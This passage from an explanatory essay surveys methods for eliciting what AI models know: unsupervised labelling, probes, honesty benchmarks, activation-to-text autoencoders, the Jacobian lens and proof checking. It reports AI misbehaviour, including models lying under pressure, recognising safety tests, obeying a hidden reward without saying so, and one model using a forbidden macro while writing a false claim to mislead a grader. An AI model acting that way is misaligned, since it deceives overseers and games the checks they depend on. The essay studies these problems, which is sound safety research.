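ICM came within about a point of correct labels wherever these were available. The researchers found this suspiciously good, so they repeated the search on a file with the labels deleted. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code on a Claude model.

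On Alpaca, ICM also beat training on human labels, but the "correct" answers were the majority opinion of four people, while each human training label came from one person. ICM therefore predicted the majority opinion better than training on individual judgements did. That is useful, but it doesn't show whether the model was reporting its own view or its idea of what most people would say.

The blog task is more informative because people are bad at it. Each question pairs a post by a man with a post by a woman. Five annotators got about 60 per cent right on 100 test questions, against almost 80 per cent for the model trained with ICM. The researchers could check the answers because the bloggers had reported their own gender. A model that only simulated the annotators would have scored around 60 per cent, so label-free training can bring out an ability that the annotators lack. This does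 not show that the model can do the same on questions of fact that nobody can settle, because here a simple social pattern links writing style to gender, and the model had read a vast amount of writing. The dataset was also public by 2006, so the answers may have been in Llama's training data. Wen and colleagues cannot inspect that data, but they give several reasons to think that leaked answers do not explain their main results.

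One experiment showed where ICM fails by using an invented reader who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than guessing. ICM finds an idea that the model already associates with the task. If people want something else, the labels may still be coherent, and a person who could not judge the answers would have no sign that the labels followed the wrong idea.

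Models learned more from ICM's labels than from labels with the same number of random errors. Wen and colleagues suspect this is because ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, some of the remaining errors probably reflect the model's misunderstandings, and training on those labels would not correct them.

### A full assistant without labels

The claims about chatbots in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* became more modest after the first version. In that version, a reward model trained without human labels was 75.0 per cent accurate on a standard test, compared with 72.2 per cent for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. An assistant based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained with the unsupervised reward model won 60 per cent of comparisons against one trained with the human-supervised reward model.

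The revised version used the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet and a variant of ICM that handles long texts. Another of Anthropic's reward models now scored the two assistants about the same on average, rating the one trained without human labels higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and coding. With 5,000 examples, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average, most clearly on two difficult sets of questions. Wen and colleagues expect good external labels to work better in such cases, because ICM can only draw on abilities the model already has. They also still want people to write the principles a model should follow and to check that it interprets them as intended.

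*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory of why methods such as ICM and debate can improve accuracy. It treats coherence as the probability that the model, before this training, assigns to a set of behaviours taken together. On this account, optimizing for coherence favours simple explanations, which guards against overfitting to a small set of labels. The result therefore depends on the original model's probabilities. A model trained on human writing may assign high probability to a widespread error, so coherence is better evidence that the labels reflect a single idea than that the idea is true.

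### From easy questions to hard ones

People may still be able to use labels if they can label easy questions correctly. They would then train the model on those questions and hope it also answers hard ones correctly, an approach called easy-to-hard generalisation. This avoids faulty labels, but easy cases alone cannot rule out a model that reports what a person would say. The probes that did well on the quirky models' hard questions had at least been trained on easy examples of the same task.

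Canavan and colleagues gave this approach and several label-free methods harder tests. They fitted a probe on correct labels for an easy task, judging whether one number is larger than another, then tested it on school mathematics, political claims and computer commands. The label-free methods included CCS, principal component analysis and a method similar to ICM that needs less computation, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels.

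Both kinds of method became less accurate when another feature was more prominent than truth. In one test, each prompt mentioned a professor who agreed with one of two solutions, chosen at random, and most methods lost more than 10 points of accuracy. Extra exclamation marks and other punctuation changes mostly reduced accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of verb tense by less than 2. The professor's opinion was also the most realistic of these distractions, because such opinions are useful for predicting the human text that models are trained on.

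They also used real political statements, each with one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked for political leaning, every method's predictions mostly matched the political labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly all the methods still matched the political labels more closely than the factual ones. The only exceptions combined many principal components. The easy-to-hard probe matched the political labels more closely even though it had been trained on correct labels about the sizes of numbers.

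Unbalanced training examples caused less predictable problems. Someone looking for malicious commands, for instance, will have mostly harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands, making 99 or 100 per cent of the training examples safe. No method fitted on those examples scored above 0.75 at ranking safe sequences over malicious ones, where 0.5 is guessing. The easy-to-hard probe did not use these examples, so the imbalance could not affect it. It scored 0.87 with a large Llama model but only 0.67 with a smaller one. On mathematics, CCS did much worse when all the training solutions were correct, but as well as usual or better when all were wrong, which the researchers had not expected.

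They also measured confidence in the test that mixed mathematics with political value judgements. A method's relative confidence would be close to 100 per cent if its scores varied only on the mathematics, where there are right answers, and 50 per cent if its scores varied equally on both kinds of question. None of the label-free or easy-to-hard methods reached 60 per cent, even though some ranked the mathematical solutions well. Someone asking the questions could not have used these scores to tell which ones the model could answer.

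Combining easy labels with CCS, or averaging many probes, helped in some tests but not reliably. The tests did not include fine-tuning, so they don't show how the full version of ICM or weak-to-strong training would perform. Some were also artificial, and the mixture of mathematics and politics let certain methods simply separate the two subjects. Researchers could see the failures because the test questions had known answers. But Canavan and colleagues warn that a method used to detect an AI breaking the law in ways people would miss could fail without anyone noticing until serious harm had occurred.

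### Telling the model about its evaluator

Another approach is to tell the model how its feedback is flawed. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) add a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. After training, they ask the model to answer as though for a better evaluator than any it has encountered. They hope the model will learn how answers depend on the evaluator's quality and extend that pattern to an ideal evaluator. They present this as a way to elicit latent knowledge, since the model may know what an ideal evaluator would want even if nobody can supply one.

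In their first experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a Llama model to write about politics using texts with a moderate or strong slant, either progressive or conservative. Each prompt stated the slant. They then gave the model a new label, "UNBIASED", and another AI model judged whether it treated opposing requests alike. It did so 64.8 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent after training without labels and 49.4 per cent with shuffled labels. The model had scored 82.0 per cent before any of this training, so the labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by the slanted texts. The judge and the model that wrote the texts were both versions of Claude, so the researchers treat the result as indicating only the direction of the effect.

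The second experiment is closer to the problem of unreliable approval. A user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem, and a Qwen model says whether the answer is correct. The evaluator has a stated level of suggestibility, which determines the reward for agreeing with the user. When the user is wrong, the main part of the reward is as follows.

| Evaluator's suggestibility | Reward for saying "incorrect" | Reward for agreeing |
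|---|---|---|
| 0 (used only after training) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 (lowest in training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 (highest in training) | 1 | 1.5 |

When asked to answer for an evaluator with no suggestibility, the model accepted 21.6 per cent of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9 per cent after training without labels. The model learned to respond strongly to the label in six of nine runs, but in the other three it remained about as sycophantic as the original model.

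The rewards also make this test easier than it first appears. Below a suggestibility of 1, honest correction already earned more than agreement during training. The model had to generalize from fairly strict evaluators to a perfectly strict one, but the best answer was the same for both. For a question that no evaluator can judge, training would contain no such examples. An experiment on one-digit sums cannot show whether asking for an ideal evaluator would then produce the model's best knowledge or only its idea of what a very careful person would say.

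### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

A model's estimate of its chance of being right is useful only if it stays accurate on questions that weren't used in training. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, tested what happens when the topic of the questions changes.

They trained ten small open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Each model made its estimate before answering. Accuracy here means the probability a model gives to the correct option, and consistency means how strongly it favours any one option. With M options and probabilities pₖ,

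$$\text{consistency}=1+\frac{\sum_k p_k\ln p_k}{\ln M}$$

A model that spreads its probability evenly over the options has a consistency of 0. If it gives 97 per cent to one of four options and 1 per cent to each of the others, its consistency is about 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, but its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, estimates from a probe trained together with each model had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy on topics excluded from the training questions. Some of the improvement may come from reading a probe instead of asking the model for a number, but training clearly produced a useful signal.

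Whether one Qwen model's estimates tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on the subject. When the model was trained and tested on different kinds of arithmetic, its estimates correlated with accuracy at 0.99 and with consistency at 0.84. On medicine, where the test topics were further from the training topics, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The medical estimates never fell below 25 per cent, the level of guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was close to zero because it kept choosing the same wrong option.

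When Yax and colleagues tested arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, they found the same change. The models' estimates followed accuracy in arithmetic but consistency in the other subjects. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the estimate tended to match consistency rather than accuracy. The researchers explain that a model can learn from experience how well it does on a familiar subject, much as an observer might, but on an unfamiliar subject it can use only its own degree of conviction.

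Consistency is still useful because a competent model that keeps giving the same answer is usually right. Consistency fails as a signal when the model repeats a wrong answer. In a small study, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two models 100 trivia questions and sampled three more answers to each. All three agreed with the original answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. The models' stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than agreement did, with scores of 0.96 and 0.94 against 0.77 and 0.79. At least on trivia, then, untrained self-reports can be better than the ones Yax and colleagues started with.

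The models in the metacognition study were small and answered without written reasoning, so larger ones may do better. But the difficulty Yax and colleagues describe does not obviously disappear with size. A model can access its beliefs but not the truth, and it may hold a false belief from its training data as firmly as a true one. On a question far from any that people can label, a high estimate might show only that the model would give the same answer again.

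## What released models know and do not say

Researchers who plant a secret in a model know what to look for, but those studying a released model first have to find out what knowledge it contains, then check whether its answers contradict or omit that knowledge.

### Lying under pressure

MASK, the honesty test by Ren and colleagues, compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers to neutral questions. One fact it uses is that the US poverty rate was 11.4 per cent in 2020. To apply pressure, a prompt might cast the model as a campaign speechwriter and request a passage claiming that poverty has almost disappeared.

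Another language model identifies which answer each reply commits to. A contradiction counts as a lie, but an evasive reply does not. The researchers judged 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated verdicts on 86.4 per cent of them.

Among ten leading models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. None was openly honest in more than 46 per cent of cases. The models also seemed able to recognise their lies. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied, its answers matched the test's verdicts 83.6 per cent of the time.

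The scoring may partly explain why honesty fell with computing power even as accuracy rose. The honesty score is 100 minus the percentage of lies, and an answer counts as a lie only if it contradicts a stable belief. Smaller models fail the checks for consistent beliefs more often, which raises their scores. Even so, highly accurate models often lied, so knowing more does not by itself make a model honest.

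Some later scores are much higher. Scale Labs runs the test on 500 private examples, and its page was current to September 2025. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's published test results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives figures for three models from 2026.

| Model | Honesty score (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium 3 | 42.6 | Scale Labs |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 56.9 | Scale Labs |
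| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with written reasoning | 82.1 | Scale Labs |
| Claude Sonnet 4, with written reasoning | 95.3 | Scale Labs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1 | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3 | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4 | *Honesty & Hallucinations* |

The two sources may have run the test differently, so small gaps between their results mean little. But the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 is large, which fits Ren and colleagues' suggestion that honesty depends mostly on how developers design and fine-tune a model.

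A model that scores 95 on MASK may give a plainly honest answer in only 60 to 70 per cent of cases, because according to Scale Labs between about 25 and 35 per cent of replies are evasive or come from models without a clear belief. MASK also uses only facts that people can verify. It doesn't count omissions, so a model could get a perfect score while leaving out almost everything it had noticed.

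### Turning activations into sentences

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic translate a model's activations into text to find what its outputs leave out. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) uses two modified copies of the model and leaves the original unchanged.

1. The original model reads a text, and the researchers record its activation at one token, usually from a layer about two thirds of the way through the network.
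2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives this activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation.
4. Training adjusts the reconstructor to bring its output closer to the original, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this possible.

Nobody tells the verbalizer what an activation means. But a fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given one, so the researchers first train both copies on summaries. Another Claude model writes the summaries after reading the text and imagining what a language model would be thinking about at that point. The researchers acknowledge that this method introduces unknown biases.

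They measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained. If h is the original activation, ĥ the rebuilt one and h̄ the average over many texts, then

$$\text{fraction explained}=1-\frac{E\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{E\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

A reconstructor that always guessed the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The copies typically score 0.3 to 0.4 after learning from the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

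### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

A score of 0.7 leaves 30 per cent of the variation unexplained. If a belief accounts for only a small part of an activation, the description can omit it without lowering the score much.

The two copies could also develop a private code, for example by using sentence order to convey information that a human reader would miss. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so the ordinary meaning of the text seems to carry most of the information.

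False details are a more common problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 read the first line of a couplet about a man grabbing a carrot, one description included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Deleting true claims from descriptions harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports that claims about general topics were accurate about 64 per cent of the time, and specific quotations or numbers 24 per cent. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. Researchers can check only claims about the text in this way, and the rates may differ for claims about the model's reasoning.

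The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may infer things the activation doesn't encode. Suppose an activation encodes only that an engineer is about to shut down an AI and is having an affair. A copy of Claude acting as the verbalizer might recognise a typical safety test and write "safety evaluation". The reconstructor might then rebuild the activation quite well, because it associates that phrase with this kind of story, even though the original model had never considered whether it was in a test.

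Some descriptions have nevertheless led the researchers to discoveries they could confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred from weak evidence that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers suspected that the model's training data contained questions translated into English but paired with untranslated answers, and they later found such data.

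They also tested whether the descriptions captured something that influenced the model's answers. In one experiment, a user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took a description of the activation at the end of the formula, changed "reward" to "penalty", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference to the model's own activation made the model give odd numbers more often, and had a larger effect than adding a random change. This suggests that the description captured a cause of the behaviour, although the experiment was sensitive to details and didn't seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

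### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used these readings before releasing Opus 4.6 to find out whether the model recognised its safety tests. A model that thinks it is in a test may behave better than it would in real use, which would lead developers to overestimate its safety. In one test, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In the example from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him and wrote nothing about a test, but the descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

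To measure how often this happened, the researchers examined transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability. They took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and had another model read the description for each one. They counted a transcript as aware if any description referred to a test. They also graded 186 descriptions themselves and agreed with the automated grader on 97 per cent of them.

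By this measure, awareness exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its output. Stated awareness exceeded 5 per cent only in the blackmail evaluation. For comparison, the measure flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude to write code, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the readings showed awareness in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, and on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks. The rate was below 1 per cent in ordinary conversations with users.

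These percentages are not estimates of how strongly the model believed it was in a test. They also depend heavily on the rule that one description in 50 is enough. If the descriptions were independent, then a rate of 0.6 per cent for each would be enough to flag 26 per cent of transcripts:

$$1-(1-0.006)^{50}\approx 0.26$$

The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail evaluation, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens next to an explicit mention of a test did not refer to a test.

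Nobody can observe directly what Opus 4.6 believed, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed when that belief should change.

| What they changed | What happened to the readings |
|---|---|
| The source of the transcript: evaluations or real use | Awareness was higher on many evaluations and low in real use |
| The activations, by adding or subtracting a direction associated with being tested | Awareness rose when they added it and fell when they subtracted it, on all six evaluations tried |
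| The wording, by making test questions sound like real requests | Awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were within noise |

The second check shows that the verbalizer can detect the direction when it is strong, but not that the model was using it beforehand. The other two checks changed the text as well as, presumably, the model's belief. A verbalizer that guessed from the subject matter would have given similar results, since realistic requests look less like tests to any reader. Awareness was also low in real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempts to get around its safeguards, which partly answers this objection because it shows that the verbalizer was not simply calling anything alarming a test. The checks support using the readings to compare evaluations, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend, but not to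 determine what the model believed in a particular conversation.

Anthropic was studying its own model, with tools made from that model, and some of the graders were Claude models. Outsiders can't repeat the audit without access to Opus 4.6's activations, but they can test the method because Anthropic has released the code and trained versions for several open models.

Descriptions of a model's activations can also suggest a motive for behavior that is already visible. In training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script stating that it had not. Anyone who read the script could see that this was false, but only the activation descriptions suggested that the line was meant to mislead an automated grader.

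A reading that shows nothing wrong is weaker evidence than one that shows a problem. Anthropic also tested the method on a model trained to conceal its motive, which was to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. Without seeing the training data, automated investigators with NLAs missed the motive in most attempts. They found it in 12 to 15 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent for investigators with other tools. The choice of layer also mattered, because readings from a later layer showed the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

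### Words a model is ready to say

A different method looks for individual words that a model is in a position to say, whether or not it says them. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It estimates how a small change in an activation would alter what the model says, at that point or later in the text. One passage could give a misleading result, so the researchers average the effect over 1,000 prompts:

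$$J_\ell=E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here h at layer ℓ and token t is the activation they want to read, and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one, t′. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ shows its average effect on the final layer. The model's usual last step then converts the result into a score for each word in its vocabulary:

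$$\text{lens}(h_\ell)=\text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The highest-scoring words are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to say. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it only counted. But the lens showed "halfway" and "done" while it counted, along with "thoughts" and "consciousness". In other examples, the lens identified a bug in some code and the function of a protein the model had seen only as a raw sequence.

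Only a few of these word-like representations are strongly active at a time, and most of what the model represents lies outside them. Those few seem especially useful. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active among them, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers suppressed the whole set, the model still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts, but struggled with more complex reasoning.

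Gurnee and colleagues compare this set to the global workspace, which a theory in neuroscience describes as the small part of what the brain processes that people can report and reason with. Two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory comment on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). They wrote it after several rounds of discussion with one of the Anthropic researchers, who revised the report partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the results do not show whether Claude has experiences. The argument about latent knowledge depends only on the finding about which information a model can report.

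The lens also supports the audit of Opus 4.6. In some safety tests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" even though the model had not called the scenario a test. Removing the corresponding representations could bring out malicious behaviour that had not appeared before. So recognising a test may affect how a model behaves, although the removal could also have disturbed the model in some other way.

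If the account is right, asking a model can draw out only part of the information it holds. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can report and reason with a small set of representations but can't report a much larger volume of processing. That processing can still affect its answers, as the fluent writing and simple recall show. For instance, a model might correctly predict that a bank will fail but be unable to name the faint signals that led to the prediction. Making the model more honest would not reveal those signals, so researchers would have to find them in its activations.

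When the lens produces a list containing "fake", the list doesn't show what the model considers fake or how sure it is. The basic lens also finds only concepts that match a single token in the vocabulary, so it might show nothing recognisable if a model had worked out something for which people have no word. This is a serious restriction for questions beyond human knowledge, where new concepts are most likely to matter.

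Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests that training a model on what it would say can change how it reasons silently. They trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens. Removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement.

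### Asking a model about itself

A model can state that Paris is the capital of France without observing anything about itself. But it may need introspection to report accurately whether it took a scenario for a test, or how it reached an answer. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* observes that the more robust the evidence for introspection, the more we might rely on a model's reports of what it feels. The same reasoning applies to these other reports. So far the evidence for introspection is mixed.

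Anthropic tested introspection by adding the activation pattern for a concept to a model, then asking whether the model noticed anything. According to the press report *LLMs show a “highly unreliable” capacity to describe their own internal processes*, the best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, identified the concept 20 per cent of the time. When asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 succeeded 42 per cent of the time. The 20 per cent rate is far better than guessing, because a model could name any of a huge number of concepts, but a user could not rely on reports that are wrong or missing in four cases out of five. The effect also disappeared when the researchers added the concept too early or too late in the network.

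Binder and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence that a model has some special access to itself. A model predicted its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. If the records had contained everything relevant, the second model should have done as well.

The main challenge to such claims concerns what counts as introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation. They asked models about their temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next token. A model can infer its temperature from how erratic its text looks, but so can anyone else who reads the text. Models that seemed to introspect by a looser definition failed this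 stricter test.

Asking a model afterwards whether it thought it was in a test, an obvious alternative to reading activations, has the same problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the question may prompt the model to connect clues it had not connected before. Its answer could then be a sincere guess about the transcript rather than a memory of what it had represented earlier. A deceptive model could also lie.

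Researchers could compare the model's answer with that of another model shown the same transcript. If both did equally well, the first would have shown no special knowledge of itself. But to score the answers, researchers need to know the internal state being reported. They know the temperature and the added concept because they chose them. They don't choose what a model believes about a question that people cannot answer, so they cannot score a report of that belief in the same way.

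## Answers that were confirmed afterwards

Researchers can score an answer that nobody knew in advance if a proof, an experiment or an event later settles the question. Such cases are the most direct evidence that models can give people knowledge they lacked. In some cases researchers read the knowledge from a model's activations, and in others they asked a model to work on a problem.

### Chess ideas that grandmasters learned from a program

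Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess without human games or advice, and it plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's activations for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four leading grandmasters.

To choose a move, AlphaZero explores a tree of possible continuations and picks the line it rates best. The researchers compared that line with lines it had rejected. Suppose AlphaZero prefers a line because it makes the pieces more active. Some direction v in the activations should then score higher along the chosen line than along a rejected one. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations after t moves of each line, the condition is

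$$v\cdot z_t^{+} > v\cdot z_t^{-}\quad\text{for every } t$$

When AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them may be arbitrary. Of the directions that met the conditions, they looked for the one with the fewest non-zero entries, to keep out irrelevant information.

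Like Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the method finds a direction from contrasts alone, so nobody has to label any positions. *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* connects it to Burns's argument that label-free methods should keep working on superhuman systems.

The researchers then filtered the directions for novelty and teachability. For novelty, they searched two of the network's late layers, where activations from AlphaZero's games varied in more independent ways than those from grandmasters' games. They kept only directions with information specific to AlphaZero's games. To test teachability, they showed positions illustrating a concept to another AI that had not learned it, and kept the concept if the examples helped that AI play similar positions.

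In one position they found this way, White's queen and rooks are close to a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and regroups on the other side of the board. This is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

The grandmasters solved puzzles of this kind before and after studying AlphaZero's moves. Afterwards they chose AlphaZero's moves more often, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans behind them. Schut and colleagues say only that the results "suggest" an improvement, which is reasonable for a study of four people. Practice with the puzzles may account for some of the gain.

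The scores measured agreement with AlphaZero, so they show that the grandmasters learned its ideas but not that the ideas are right. The evidence that they are right is AlphaZero's record of winning. Nobody can prove which move is best in most positions, but a program that beats everyone probably chooses good moves, so its record is a reason to trust individual moves that people cannot verify.

This is encouraging for elicitation, but language models are harder to trust than AlphaZero, which was rewarded for winning rather than for human approval and never learned to predict what people would say. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because new ideas are easier to validate there than in science or medicine.

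### What a proof assistant certifies

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of about 4,000 problems, and that the average result used as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The results came from the model's written output, not from reading its activations. According to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, would treat that account as unverified until others can run the model.

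People can struggle to tell whether a long proof is correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about an earlier set of research problems, notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. OpenAI therefore provided versions of many of the October manuscripts in Lean, a programming language for proofs.

A proof in Lean states the theorem and every step in formal notation. Lean checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and what came before. Anyone can repeat the check, and it doesn't matter whether the author was honest, careful or human. An author can leave a gap by writing "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, so readers look for that word. Quartz (2026) reports that it appears nowhere in the proofs that OpenAI released in August for ten long-standing problems.

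Lean certifies that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether the formal statement says what they meant. Natural numbers in Lean cannot be negative, for example, so subtraction stops at zero and 3 − 5 is 0. Lean will therefore accept a proof that, for every natural number n,

$$n-(n+1)=0$$

A reader who assumes ordinary arithmetic would expect −1. A statement can also have conditions that nothing meets. Any theorem about even primes greater than two is true, whatever it claims, because there are no such primes. Research problems involve many layers of definitions, and a mistake in one could turn a famous conjecture into a trivial statement. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* notes that independent mathematicians still have to assess a result's assumptions and significance.

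Checking the statement and its definitions is still much less work than checking the whole proof. They may take up a page or two, while the proof may run to a hundred pages that nobody can follow. Experts might have argued for years about whether such a proof was correct, but with Lean they only have to check that the statement and definitions have the intended meaning.

Confirming that an answer is correct also doesn't establish that it is new. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the solutions had already been published. The website listed the problems as open only because its owner, Thomas Bloom, did not know of a solution. GPT-5's answers were useful because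 they were new to Bloom, but other people already knew them.

### The results without a formal proof

By late November, about 42 per cent of the main results in the October release had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 216 of the 372 families had no Lean proof for it. OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some unformalised results could have faults.

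The first faults appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. It also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs or correct claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Infobae's November article credits outside experts with finding the problem, but Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it.

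Three withdrawals out of 722, or 0.4 per cent, may understate the error rate, because few people have had time to check the others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his area, number theory. He found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

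Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not understand the paper. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, about a high-profile result and got a reply describing it as "a serious hallucination". That reply may be wrong, since a weaker model can fail to follow a correct proof. But a reader unable to judge the mathematics could not tell whether the result or the reply was right.

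Some press reports made the results sound more settled than they were. Engadget reported that the mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release had confirmed the breakthroughs, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed the findings.

The unformalised results are more informative than the formalised ones about whether the model can be trusted. Lean rejects bad proofs, so a model that was wrong nine times out of ten could still produce a long list of certified theorems if it made enough attempts. The certificates show that the model can find proofs people lacked, but they don't show that its answers are reliable. Each unformalised result is a claim that the model was correct, made before anyone had certified it, and later formalisation can show how often such claims are right.

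That record would be more useful if OpenAI published the model's failures. Sutherland has asked the company to release the problems that the model did not solve, which OpenAI says number in the thousands. Willison (2026) had noticed the same gap in August, when OpenAI said that each solved problem cost less than $2,000 but did not say how many problems it had spent that much on without solving them. A list of unsolved problems would show how capable the model is. To judge its reliability, people would also need to know how often it wrongly claimed to have a proof.

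### A signal in blood samples

The best example of researchers reading something from a model and then testing it without the model comes from medicine. Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA and on methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. A classifier that used the model's activations could detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, worked out what the classifier relied on and describes how in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*.

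1. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a few features from a large set.
2. They traced which features most affected the diagnosis. Nine of them accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed the length of the DNA fragments.
3. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the training data.
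4. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression to those 11 measures and tested it on 25 people from a separate study.

The second step surprised the researchers, because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation and not to fragment length. So they repeated the last two steps with measures based on methylation and on the types of cell the DNA came from.

| Measures used | AUROC on the 25 new people | 95% interval |
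|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
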